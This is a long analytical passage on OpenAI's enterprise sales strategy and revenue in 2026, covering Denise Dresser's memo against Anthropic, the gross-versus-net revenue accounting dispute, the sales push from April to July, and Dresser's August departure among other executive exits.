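Dresser also criticised Anthropic's values, writing that the company had built its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win over time. Dario Amodei does often warn about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic restricts some models, offering Mythos 5.1, for example, only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. But it also sells Claude to about 40 million smaller customers, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep AI for an elite.

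Control of Anthropic itself is concentrated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that the company's seven co-founders would together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters after the IPO. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trust helps it balance profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who distrusts the founders could reasonably dislike this arrangement, but it gives them control over one company, and Dresser's charge was about who should control AI in general.

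### The $8 billion dispute

Dresser's most specific accusation, as she told staff, was that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is" and that its $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high. Without the $8 billion, Anthropic would be at $22 billion, behind OpenAI at $24 billion.

The argument is about sales through cloud partners. When a company buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon collects the money and keeps a fee. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting everything the customer pays as revenue and recording the fee as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI reported sales through Azure net, counting as revenue only what Microsoft passed on.

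Long, citing Reuters' calculations, put the fees that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google in 2025 at about 16 cents per dollar of sales. OpenAI received about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spent on its models through Azure, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*. A $100 sale at those rates looks like this:

| | Claude, gross (Anthropic's method) | Claude, net | OpenAI on Azure, gross | OpenAI on Azure, net (OpenAI's method) |
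|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $84 | $100 | $20 |
| Partner's share, recorded as an expense | $16 | none | $80 | none |
| Left for the AI company | $84 | $84 | $20 | $20 |

The choice of method changes the revenue but not the money left over, so Anthropic does not become any more profitable by reporting gross.

If Dresser's $8 billion was all the partners' share, and every one of Anthropic's sales had gone through a partner, the partners would have had to keep an average of 26.7 per cent of the $30 billion. But cloud marketplaces supplied only 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is $14.4 billion of a $30 billion run rate, and the partners would have had to keep 56 per cent of it to account for the $8 billion.

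At 16 per cent, they would have kept about $2.3 billion. The 2025 fee may not have applied exactly in April 2026, but another estimate agrees with it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said net reporting would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. On $30 billion, that is $1.8 billion to $3 billion. Dresser was right that gross reporting made Anthropic look bigger, but her figure was probably around three times too high.

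Albergotti's article, published two days before the memo, suggests where the $8 billion may have come from. A person familiar with the numbers told him that the two methods produced a discrepancy of up to $8 billion, but this was the amount OpenAI would add to its own run rate if it switched to gross reporting. If OpenAI receives 20 cents of each dollar, that discrepancy implies Azure sales of $10 billion a year, of which OpenAI counted $2 billion. Dresser, or whoever prepared her figures, may have taken the amount OpenAI left out of its own revenue and subtracted it from Anthropic's. Or OpenAI may have made a separate calculation that happened to give the same result.

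Which company was ahead depends on whether revenue is counted gross or net. OpenAI has up to $32 billion gross and Anthropic $30 billion, but OpenAI has $24 billion net and Anthropic about $27.7 billion. The order changes because Microsoft kept 80 per cent of each Azure sale, while Anthropic's partners kept much less. Microsoft presumably kept so much because it ran the models on its own servers, whereas Anthropic has to pay for computing out of its $84, so the net figures are not quite comparable either.

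US accounting rules leave some room for judgement here. A company reports gross revenue if it is the "principal", meaning it controls the service before the customer receives it, and net revenue if it is an "agent" that arranges for someone else to provide the service. Accountants look at who is responsible for delivering the service and who sets the price, among other things. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can come to different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

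Anthropic considers itself the principal in its cloud sales. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal on Azure, and the rules allow both choices. In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had been telling investors and staff that Anthropic's revenue was inflated by billions. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting standards and reported gross revenue because it was the principal. Its prospectus gives the same reason, adding that Anthropic sets the prices and delivers the service. This addresses the charge of improper accounting but doesn't make the two companies' totals comparable. Gross figures for OpenAI also circulated later.

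OpenAI's own total also included the 20 per cent of its revenue that it paid to Microsoft. If a customer bought $100 of API use directly from OpenAI, OpenAI recorded $100 and passed $20 to Microsoft. The rules allow this too, since OpenAI was selling its own service. But neither OpenAI's $24 billion nor Anthropic's $30 billion measured what the company kept.

Apart from the treatment of partners, the $30 billion annualized figure fits Anthropic's later accounts. It implies revenue of about $2.3 billion in 28 days. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter (about $1.6 billion a month) and $11.6 billion in the second (nearly $3.9 billion a month), so $2.3 billion around the end of March is plausible.

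### How the press and analysts received the memo

Most reporters focused more on the companies Dresser had criticised than on her sales plan. The Decoder summarised the memo's priorities but noted her unusually sharp tone about Anthropic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* joked in its headline that the new strategy was to attack Anthropic. Windows Central saw open hostility towards Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors. GeekWire, based near Amazon's Seattle headquarters, treated the memo as a high-profile endorsement of Amazon's cloud.

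Thompson paid more attention to the strategy. He noticed that Dresser began by playing down models' raw ability, and that she promised Spud would be OpenAI's smartest model yet without promising it would be the industry's best. He took this as a sign that OpenAI did not think it was winning on ability. He may be right, but Dresser was a sales chief who had just met hundreds of customers, so she had other reasons to write about how well AI fit their needs. She had made the same complaint about disconnected AI tools in her public note.

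Thompson also argued that the plan's focus on businesses could leave consumers to companies that earn money from advertising, chiefly Google and Meta. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT four months earlier, and consumers still supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

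## The sales push and its results, April to July 2026

In the three months after the memo, OpenAI launched the deployment company, started selling its main models through Amazon and cut the prices of some products. Its business revenue grew quickly and jumped in July, when it probably overtook consumer revenue. Over the same months, the share of American businesses paying OpenAI hardly changed, and Anthropic passed it on that measure.

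### The deployment company

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, the private equity venture Lightcap had moved to in April, on 11 May. Its engineers work inside large organisations and install OpenAI's models there.

In a typical job, as OpenAI (2026) describes it, the engineers first look for the places where AI would be worth most to the customer. They choose a few tasks with its managers and staff, then design, build and test a system for each one, connected to the customer's data and controls. At a supermarket chain, for example, they might start with suppliers' invoices, connecting a model to the purchase records and payment software and setting an amount above which a person must approve the payment. If the system works, the chain keeps paying for the model each time an invoice arrives, after the engineers have left.

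DeployCo started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect a customer's software). The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. OpenAI kept a majority of the shares and control. Axios had reported in April that DeployCo was valued at $10 billion before new investment. At that value, $4 billion would buy about 29 per cent of the company, which is consistent with OpenAI keeping its majority.

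Private equity firms are useful partners because they own companies and can press the managers to adopt AI. According to OpenAI, DeployCo's investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. There were far fewer engineers to work with those businesses. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* describes Tomoro as a London firm founded in 2023. If teams of five spent three months with each customer, Tomoro's staff could serve about 120 customers a year. OpenAI planned to use part of the $4 billion to buy more such firms.

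OpenAI promised that Tomoro's staff would be at DeployCo "from day one", but the purchase of Tomoro still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI expected it to take some months. DeployCo therefore could not have added much to OpenAI's revenue by July.

Some of the investors, including Goldman Sachs and BBVA, were also customers. A bank that owns part of DeployCo has a reason to buy from OpenAI beyond the quality of its products, so its contracts are weaker evidence of that quality. McKinsey and Capgemini, two of the four Frontier Alliance consultancies, also invested. OpenAI named only 15 of the 19 investors, and the other two consultancies, BCG and Accenture, were not among those named. Both firms earn money from the kind of work DeployCo does.

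Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* notes that Anthropic had already made a similar arrangement with private equity firms, so DeployCo was partly a way to keep up with Anthropic. Dresser did not run DeployCo, but her salespeople could now offer a hesitant customer both the product and the people to install it.

### Selling through Amazon

Amazon began offering OpenAI models on Bedrock to a limited group of customers on 28 April. The offering included the latest models, Codex and a service for running agents, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex became generally available there in June, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon later added the GPT-5.6 models (Amazon, 2026).

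Bedrock charges the same prices as OpenAI. One reason to buy through Bedrock is that large companies often commit to a minimum spend on AWS, usually in return for a discount, and their use of OpenAI's models counts towards it. Suppose a retailer has committed to spend $10 million this year but is on track to spend $9 million. It owes Amazon the last $1 million either way, so it can buy $1 million of Codex through Bedrock at no extra cost. Buying the same Codex use directly from OpenAI would cost it another $1 million.

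To use Codex through Amazon Bedrock, a customer sets Bedrock as the provider in Codex's settings. OpenAI promises that Amazon then processes all the customer's data. Programmers can still work in the Codex desktop app, on the command line or in the code editor Visual Studio Code.

Most AWS customers could not buy the models until June, so Amazon may have added to July's revenue but could have added little to spring revenue.

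### Cheaper products

OpenAI cut the price of ChatGPT Business seats in April and also gave away some Codex use. In May, Ramp asked in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) whether these "Codex freebies" and the new GPT-5.5 would reverse the trend against OpenAI. Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and its economists use the payments to study what companies buy.

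Businesses had begun to worry about the size of their AI bills. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring. According to The Next Web, Friar told shareholders in August that customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or encouraging staff to use as much AI as possible, to looking at the cost per unit of intelligence. She pointed to recent price cuts across OpenAI's models and said the newest model was 54 per cent more efficient at agentic coding.

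The 54 per cent could mean that the new model needs 54 per cent fewer tokens for the same job, or that it does 54 per cent more work with each token. A coding job that costs $4.90 at GPT-5.2's prices would cost $2.25 at those prices under the first reading and $3.18 under the second, so OpenAI would earn less per job either way.

The model price cuts probably came too late to explain much of the growth before August. Ramp wrote in its letter on June's spending, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, that the big American labs had not yet made broad price cuts.

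### How Dresser ran the sales organisation

Dresser oversaw a commercial organisation of roughly 1,200 people, according to *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026). Rosenthal's sales organisation had reached just over 300. Dresser did not hire all of the additional staff, because OpenAI kept recruiting between Rosenthal's departure and Dresser's arrival, and in April she inherited most of Lightcap's commercial teams. The 1,200 may also include types of staff Rosenthal did not manage.

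Dresser did much of the selling herself. One of Forlini's sources said she was "always on the road" to meet prospective customers, "almost like the most senior salesperson" in the organisation. This can make sense when a single contract can be worth $100 million and the customer's chief executive wants to meet someone of similar rank, but it leaves less time for managing 1,200 people. She seems to have made up for it by working long hours, and sometimes rang a colleague late on a weekend night for a long talk.

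Dresser also tried to set up reliable, granular reporting, a former employee told Forlini. In a sales organisation, this usually means that managers can see every possible deal, how far it has got, what it may be worth and when the customer is likely to sign. OpenAI would also need to track each customer's usage after signing. A finance chief preparing for an IPO needs these records to forecast revenue. The employee's wording suggests that the reporting was poor when Dresser arrived, but Forlini does not say whether Dresser fixed it.

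In the Americas, the sales staff divided customers by industry. Kaylin Voss, who joined as head of the region around March, told Fortune in July that her groups included telecommunications, retail, consumer goods and manufacturing. Her teams also focused on cybersecurity, getting customers to use what they had bought, and showing that it was worth the money.

Current and former staff told Forlini that constant change over the past few years had exhausted them. Some of that change came before Dresser, but her push for reorganisation and the April reshuffle will have added to it.

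Dresser also became OpenAI's public face for business customers. She told CNBC in an interview posted on 11 May, the day DeployCo launched, that enterprise adoption was "at a tipping point". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Says Enterprises Seek Help With AI Innovation* reported her saying that companies were adopting the latest models but often struggled to keep up with "compounded innovation", which was a good argument for DeployCo's engineers. She often spoke to reporters and was the main presenter at an OpenAI event on enterprise AI, where she interviewed Altman on stage, according to Axios.

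### How many businesses paid OpenAI

Ramp publishes a monthly estimate of how many American businesses pay for AI, based on its own customers' card payments and paid invoices. The June index covered more than 70,000 businesses. Each firm counts once, whether it spends $20 or $2 million. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, so the trend is more useful than the exact level.

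| 2026 | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March (old method) | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April (old method) | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| April (new method) | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| May (new method) | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| June (new method) | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July (new method) | 39.7% | 43.5% |

The March figures come from Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). Ramp published its first April figures in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, which showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in the month of Dresser's memo. In June, Ramp changed its method to capture more of what large companies spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) gives the May shares under the new method and the change since April. The table's second pair of April figures is calculated from these. Under the new method, OpenAI was still about a percentage point ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May.

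It's therefore uncertain whether OpenAI lost customers in April, as the old method suggested. But Anthropic clearly grew faster from April to July, gaining 5 percentage points while OpenAI gained 0.1.

Ramp reported in May that 52 per cent of the firms that used either OpenAI or Anthropic used both. If that rate is applied to April's original figures, about 23 per cent of all businesses in the index paid both companies, 9.5 per cent paid only OpenAI and 11.6 per cent paid only Anthropic. About seven in ten of OpenAI's customers were therefore also paying Anthropic, so a salesperson at either company could gain a lot of revenue from existing customers.

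Anthropic was strongest among firms that had adopted AI early. In March it already led in software and information, in finance and in professional services, and it led by 66 per cent to 59 among firms with venture capital funding. OpenAI led in every other industry, including those of Voss's retailers and manufacturers. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expected the rest of the market to follow the early adopters to Anthropic within months.

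Ramp also measures spending on tokens for a smaller group of businesses that leans towards technology firms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 23 per cent of what these businesses spent on OpenAI's models in July. Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 accounted for 11.4 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models, and brought in about 75 per cent as much money as Sol. By these figures, the group spent roughly one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. Anthropic's lead in spending was larger than its lead in customers, at least among technology firms.

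### Revenue from April to July

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had to answer concerns that the company was missing internal targets. She told Bloomberg on 30 April that OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level", but would not claim that it had "hit on absolutely everything" (*OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products*, 2026). OpenAI declined to give revenue figures.

Anthropic reported that its run rate passed $47 billion in May, up from $30 billion in April. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, wrote that OpenAI had apparently just passed $30 billion, and thought its silence about its own figure was revealing. The two companies' different ways of counting cloud sales explain only a small part of the gap. Even if net reporting lowered Anthropic's total by 10 per cent, the top of the range given by Axios' source, it would still have been about $42 billion. Dresser had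 argued in April that OpenAI was really ahead, but by late May that was no longer plausible under either method.

OpenAI's growth then picked up. Friar told staff on 29 July that annualized revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, according to Quartz (2026), which cited CNBC's account of the meeting. Taken literally, this means little, because a year's revenue should be larger than a quarter's. She may have meant that OpenAI added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. The published figures do not quite support that, since they imply a rise of about $9 billion from April to June and less than $7 billion in July. However, those figures are rounded, and the $24 billion for April is an estimate from monthly revenue.

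On 13 August Bloomberg reported that the run rate had passed $40 billion, about twice its level at the end of 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's performance. It also quoted an internal announcement in which Brockman told staff that the run rate grew by more than 20 per cent in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The next day Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. "We entered the year at 60-40," she said, according to a person at the meeting, adding that enterprise had since grown much faster than expected.

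### What grew by 32 per cent

Accounts of these announcements disagree about a second growth figure for July, 32 per cent. The Next Web wrote that "business customers" were up 32 per cent, which sounds like a count of customers. Ifeng's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report on the shareholder meeting, said that enterprise customers grew 32 per cent and consumer revenue grew 20 per cent.

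The 32 per cent is growth in annualized revenue from businesses. Axios reported it that way on 13 August and credited the original story to DealBook, the New York Times' business newsletter. Sina's *ARR或飙至400亿美元，OpenAI营收翻倍，企业业务成为增长核心引擎* (2026) also describes the figure as revenue growth and attributes it to Brockman. Friar later repeated both numbers at a Goldman Sachs conference. Yang, relaying another CNBC report in *OpenAI企业业务"势头强劲"， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, writes that Friar said the total run rate rose 20 per cent from June to July and the enterprise business 32 per cent.

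The other readings do not fit the rest of the evidence. OpenAI had more than a million business customers, so a 32 per cent rise would have meant over 300,000 new ones in a month, but Ramp saw the share of businesses paying OpenAI rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If consumer revenue had grown by 20 per cent and enterprise revenue by 32 per cent, total revenue would have grown by about 26 per cent, well above the 20 per cent that Friar gave.

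With the right reading, it is possible to work out roughly what happened in July. Friar did not give the exact split, so suppose that enterprise was exactly half of a $40 billion total:

| Annualized revenue | June | July | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $33.3 billion | $40 billion | 20% |
| Enterprise | $15.2 billion | $20 billion | 32% |
| Consumer | $18.2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |

On this assumption, enterprise made up about 45 per cent of June's revenue and nearly three quarters of July's increase. The result does not depend much on the exact split. For enterprise to have made up half of June's revenue, it would have needed 55 per cent of July's, so it most likely overtook consumer revenue in July or the first days of August. Consumer revenue here means all other revenue, including advertising, which was approaching a run rate of $1 billion.

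July's growth was also unusually fast. If enterprise made up 40 per cent of the $24 billion run rate at the start of April, it grew from $9.6 billion then to $15.2 billion by June. That is an average of about 16 per cent a month, half of July's rate.

### How much of the growth was Dresser's work

Brockman and Axios both gave Dresser some of the credit. Brockman thanked her at the shareholder meeting for building the enterprise foundation, but he was speaking the day after OpenAI announced her departure, when an executive would be unlikely to criticize her. Axios wrote that she had helped OpenAI catch up with the competition but did not explain how it had reached that view.

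The pattern of growth is better evidence of Dresser's contribution. Axios reported that big enterprises accounted for most of July's rise, and these customers need salespeople, contracts and help after signing. OpenAI's share of businesses in Ramp's index was flat while its enterprise revenue rose by a third in a month, so most of the new money must have come from existing customers. Dresser's customer success staff were responsible for persuading them to buy more. Large deals also take months to negotiate and set up, so some of July's revenue probably came from meetings she held in the winter and spring.

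But existing customers can also spend more without talking to a salesperson. A programmer whose company already pays for Codex by usage can increase the bill just by giving it longer jobs. Ramp's data show that heavy users spent more on AI. The top 1 per cent of firms spent about $7,450 per employee in May and, by the revised estimate in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, nearly $8,000 in July. These figures cover all AI suppliers, not just OpenAI.

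At the July staff meeting, Friar and Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, attributed the growth mostly to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, by then the name of an agent for office tasks. Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had been playing catch-up with Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources credited coding software, subscriptions and advertising. Neither explanation included the sales force, although Friar, the finance chief, had some reason to praise the products when speaking to the staff who build them.

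Consumer revenue, which grew by about 10 per cent in July, offers a rough comparison because ChatGPT subscribers also got new models but nobody in Dresser's organisation had to sell to them. Had enterprise revenue grown at the same rate, it would have reached $16.7 billion, so about $3.3 billion of its $4.8 billion increase needs another explanation. Sales work could explain some of it, but coding agents probably explain more, since businesses use them far more heavily than individuals do and a better agent gets more work immediately. The sudden acceleration also points to products, because a new model can change what customers buy within days, while a sales organisation of 1,200 people does not become twice as effective between June and July.

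The market was expanding very fast, which could account for much of the growth in OpenAI's enterprise revenue in the second quarter. That revenue rose by about 58 per cent between the start of April and June. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, grew faster. Its total revenue, most of which came from businesses, rose by 57 per cent between April and May alone.

Computing capacity also helped OpenAI. Kharazian described frequent outages and usage limits at Anthropic in the spring, and wrote that Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost very little. A programmer who reached a limit on Claude could continue in Codex, particularly at the many firms that already paid for both. But OpenAI had reserved much of its capacity before Dresser arrived.

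Other executives also made several of the decisions behind the sales push. In March, Simo had announced a shift towards business products, which executives hoped would lead to profit, as PBS's *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Amazon partnership dated from February, and DeployCo was Lightcap's project. By July, when growth was fastest, Brockman had taken over the revenue organisation and Dresser worked under him.

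Dresser most likely had a meaningful effect on how much large companies bought and a smaller effect on the overall growth rate. Measuring these effects would require her teams' win rate against Anthropic, the share of customers who renewed, and the growth of accounts with a salesperson compared with those without one. The last comparison would be the most useful because both groups had the same models at the same time.

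## The departure in August 2026 and the reasons given

Dresser started at OpenAI under Lightcap and began reporting to Simo in April. In early July, according to Forlini, Brockman took over the revenue organisation, becoming her third manager. OpenAI's enterprise revenue jumped later that month.

### How Brockman came to run sales

Brockman's takeover began with Simo's illness. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic disorder that makes the heart race when a person stands up, and she had a relapse in the spring. She told staff in a note seen by Axios that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies to keep working, and had "pushed a little too far". Brockman oversaw products during her leave. In May he took permanent charge of product strategy and combined ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one organisation, according to Wired's account of his memo, which The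 Next Web relayed in *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

Simo announced on Thursday 9 July that she was stepping down. Her illness had worsened during her leave, and she moved to a part-time advisory role, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*. About two thirds of OpenAI's organisation had reported up to her, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, so her departure left many responsibilities to reassign.

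PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on a memo from Simo, that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide Simo's work. It also cites a CNBC report that called Brockman the company's new second-in-command and said, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not plan to replace Simo.

By late August Brockman ran nearly all of OpenAI's daily business. In The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, Field listed consumer products, enterprise, Codex, core infrastructure and advertising among Brockman's responsibilities. Altman remained chief executive but concentrated on research, the company's long-term direction and the IPO. Field did not think Brockman had planned to gather so much power. When executives left, their work often went to him. Dresser, for example, had taken over most of Lightcap's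 job in April, and some of it passed to Brockman when she left.

### The announcements of 11 and 13 August

Lightcap announced on Tuesday 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new". He had joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was a small research laboratory, and had been its chief financial officer until 2022 and its chief operating officer until April 2026. According to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026), he had created the first versions of its finance, legal and go-to-market teams, among others. He did not describe the new venture, except to say that it concerned things the world would need to get right as AI became more capable. He planned to stay for a few more weeks.

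On Thursday 13 August, OpenAI announced Dresser's exit and Rajic's appointment in the same post. Dresser was to stay for a transition period, which Axios reported would last a few weeks, and work with the business team to support customers. Rajic started in the week of 24 August, so the two may have overlapped.

Josh Kushner, an OpenAI investor, introduced Rajic to the company, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. A source familiar with the decision told Forlini that Brockman then decided to hire Rajic.

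OpenAI must have been talking to Rajic while Dresser was still in the job, because he had already accepted by the time it announced her exit. The announcement came only five weeks after Simo resigned. That is quick for hiring a president and chief operating officer from another company, so Brockman probably started looking soon after he took over the revenue organisation, if not before. But the overlap does not show that OpenAI pushed Dresser out. She may have told Brockman in July that she wanted to leave, in which case he would have looked for a successor before telling anyone else.

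Reports differ on how long Dresser worked at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* gives eight months, the technology news site The Stack gives less than nine, and The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* gives nine.

OpenAI announced Dresser's appointment on 9 December 2025, 247 days, or just over eight months, before 13 August 2026. Her remark in April about her first 90 days suggests that she started in early January, which would mean she had been there for just over seven months. Nine months is about right if she started in December and the count includes the transition period.

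### What OpenAI and Dresser said

OpenAI credited Dresser with strengthening relationships with major customers and establishing the "commercial foundation" of its business. It wrote that she would leave "to pursue other opportunities". Most of the post was about Rajic and his next task, building a "revenue operating system" for a period in which AI models would change how companies are run.

Brockman said in the post that Dresser had led the revenue organisation through a "formative period" and had "worked tirelessly to get the team to where it is today". He continued, "Dali will turn what we've learned into repeatable execution."

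In sales, repeatable execution means a standard method that many salespeople can follow. If OpenAI's revenue chief had to fly out four times to meet a bank's chief executive before the bank became a customer, she could do the same for only a few dozen customers a year. If the company worked out which steps persuaded the bank and trained its staff to repeat them with other customers, it could sell to thousands. Brockman's remark could therefore be a polite criticism of Dresser, who did much of the selling herself. It could equally mean that she had done the early work and the company now needed to expand it.

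Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave OpenAI in the coming weeks", also to pursue other opportunities. She called the chance to work with the technology "nothing short of incredible", according to Outlook Business, and said she was proud of the team and would be cheering it on. She did not name another job. She did not respond when Forlini asked her for comment later in August.

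Dresser presented the decision as her own, while OpenAI's statement did not make clear who had made it, and neither explained it. Companies and executives use the phrase "other opportunities" for both resignations and dismissals, so it does little to show which this was.

### The IPO plans

OpenAI was preparing to go public when it replaced its revenue chief. It had filed confidentially for an IPO, which lets the US regulator review a draft prospectus before investors see it. According to The Next Web, employees had just sold $7 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, and OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying the IPO to 2027 in the hope of reaching a $1 trillion valuation. By 14 August, the IPO was expected in 2027, according to *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026). Anthropic reportedly planned to list as early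 as September 2026.

The higher valuation would depend heavily on revenue. The $852 billion valuation is about 21 times OpenAI's revenue run rate of $40 billion. At the same multiple, OpenAI would need a run rate of about $47 billion to be worth $1 trillion. Another month like July, when the run rate grew by 20 per cent, would take it to $48 billion. Investors may well lower the multiple if growth slows or losses widen, but the calculation shows why OpenAI cared so much about who ran sales in the months before the IPO.

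### The other departures of 2026

The Next Web counted Dresser as the tenth senior executive to leave since April, but it named eight, including Dresser and Lightcap. Other reports add Barret Zoph and Srinivas Narayanan, which would make ten. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* mentions two more people from the company's safety work, so the total depends on who counts as senior.

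| 2026 | Executive | Job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Bill Peebles | Led the video generator Sora |
| April | Kevin Weil | Vice-president, OpenAI for Science |
| April | Srinivas Narayanan | Chief technology officer for business applications |
| April | Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer |
| June | Barret Zoph | Head of the enterprise effort |
| July | Fidji Simo | Chief executive of AGI deployment |
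| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | Formerly led AI safety teams |
| By mid-August | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist |
| By mid-August | Chloé Bakalar | Head of AI ethics |
| August | Brad Lightcap | Special projects, formerly chief operating officer |
| August | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer |

These twelve exits had different causes. Simo and Rouch were ill. OpenAI had shut down Peebles' product the month before he left. The safety staff did not work in sales, and Axios cited a Wired report that OpenAI was going through a messy reorganisation of its alignment teams, which try to make models behave as intended.

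However, the enterprise business lost an unusual number of leaders. Of the four people who led it at the start of the year, Simo and Zoph had left by mid-August, and Lightcap and Dresser had announced they were leaving.

OpenAI acknowledged to Forlini that it had made many leadership changes, but said that other fast-growing companies had similar turnover. Forlini reports no figures for comparison. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident in its remaining senior leaders. People who study technology IPOs told The Verge's Field that executives often change before a listing, which partly supports the company's view. But they considered it unusual for so many to leave so quickly, since companies know that this looks bad.

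Hinchliffe, who edits Fortune's newsletter on women in business, also noted that about two years earlier OpenAI had begun hiring experienced women for its top commercial jobs, among them Friar, Rouch, Simo and Dresser. By 13 August only Friar was still in her original role, and men had succeeded the other three.

Simo and Rouch left for health reasons, which Hinchliffe described as outside the company's control, and she pointed out that men such as Lightcap had left too. That leaves Dresser as the only one of the three whose exit OpenAI might have chosen, and one case can't show whether the company treats senior women differently. Hinchliffe was mainly concerned that fewer women now take part in OpenAI's most important business decisions. She noted that some women held senior jobs one level down, including Joy Jiao, whom Brockman made head of life sciences in the same week.

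### Anthropic and the claim of underperformance

The more specific explanations of Dresser's exit come mostly from unnamed people. One, whom Axios describes as familiar with the matter, said Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic in enterprise adoption. Axios had stated the same aim on 13 August without giving a source. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic in its post, nor did Brockman in the statement it included.

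Taylor, the board's chair, told staff in July that OpenAI had fallen behind, and Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that there was "some truth" to the criticism that the company was late to agents. Neither man connected this to Dresser.

OpenAI's revenue was behind Anthropic's in the spring. If OpenAI's annualized run rate rose steadily from $24 billion at the start of April to $33.3 billion in June, it took in about $7 billion in the second quarter, compared with Anthropic's $11.6 billion. The gap would have been only slightly smaller if Anthropic had reported its revenue on a net basis.

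OpenAI being behind is a good reason for it to want a strong revenue chief, but does not explain why it would want someone other than Dresser. She had the same goal, and much of the plan in her April memo could not have shown results within four months.

Another source told Axios that people viewed the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios does not say who held this view or whether the source worked at OpenAI. The remark was about the departures as a group, so the source may not have meant Dresser in particular. It doesn't fit Simo, who left because she was ill.

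Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was dissatisfied with its sales organisation. The organisation's reporting seems to have been poor when Dresser arrived, and staff complained of exhausting change. OpenAI also announced a partnership with a recruiting firm to strengthen the sales team. The Next Web remarked that companies happy with their sales organisations do not hire people to rebuild them. This is slightly overstated, since a company whose revenue has doubled in seven months needs recruiters anyway.

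Enterprise revenue rose 32 per cent in July, which counts against underperformance as the reason for Dresser's departure. OpenAI also used her as its public face for business customers, which would have made little sense if the company had long considered her a failure.

But July's growth may not have helped Dresser much. Friar and Taylor had credited it mostly to models and products, and Brockman ran products. He could easily have concluded that his own teams' work was driving OpenAI's growth, and that better salespeople would have sold even more. The good month may also have come too late. When Friar told staff about it on 29 July, OpenAI was 15 days from announcing Rajic, and Brockman had probably already met him.

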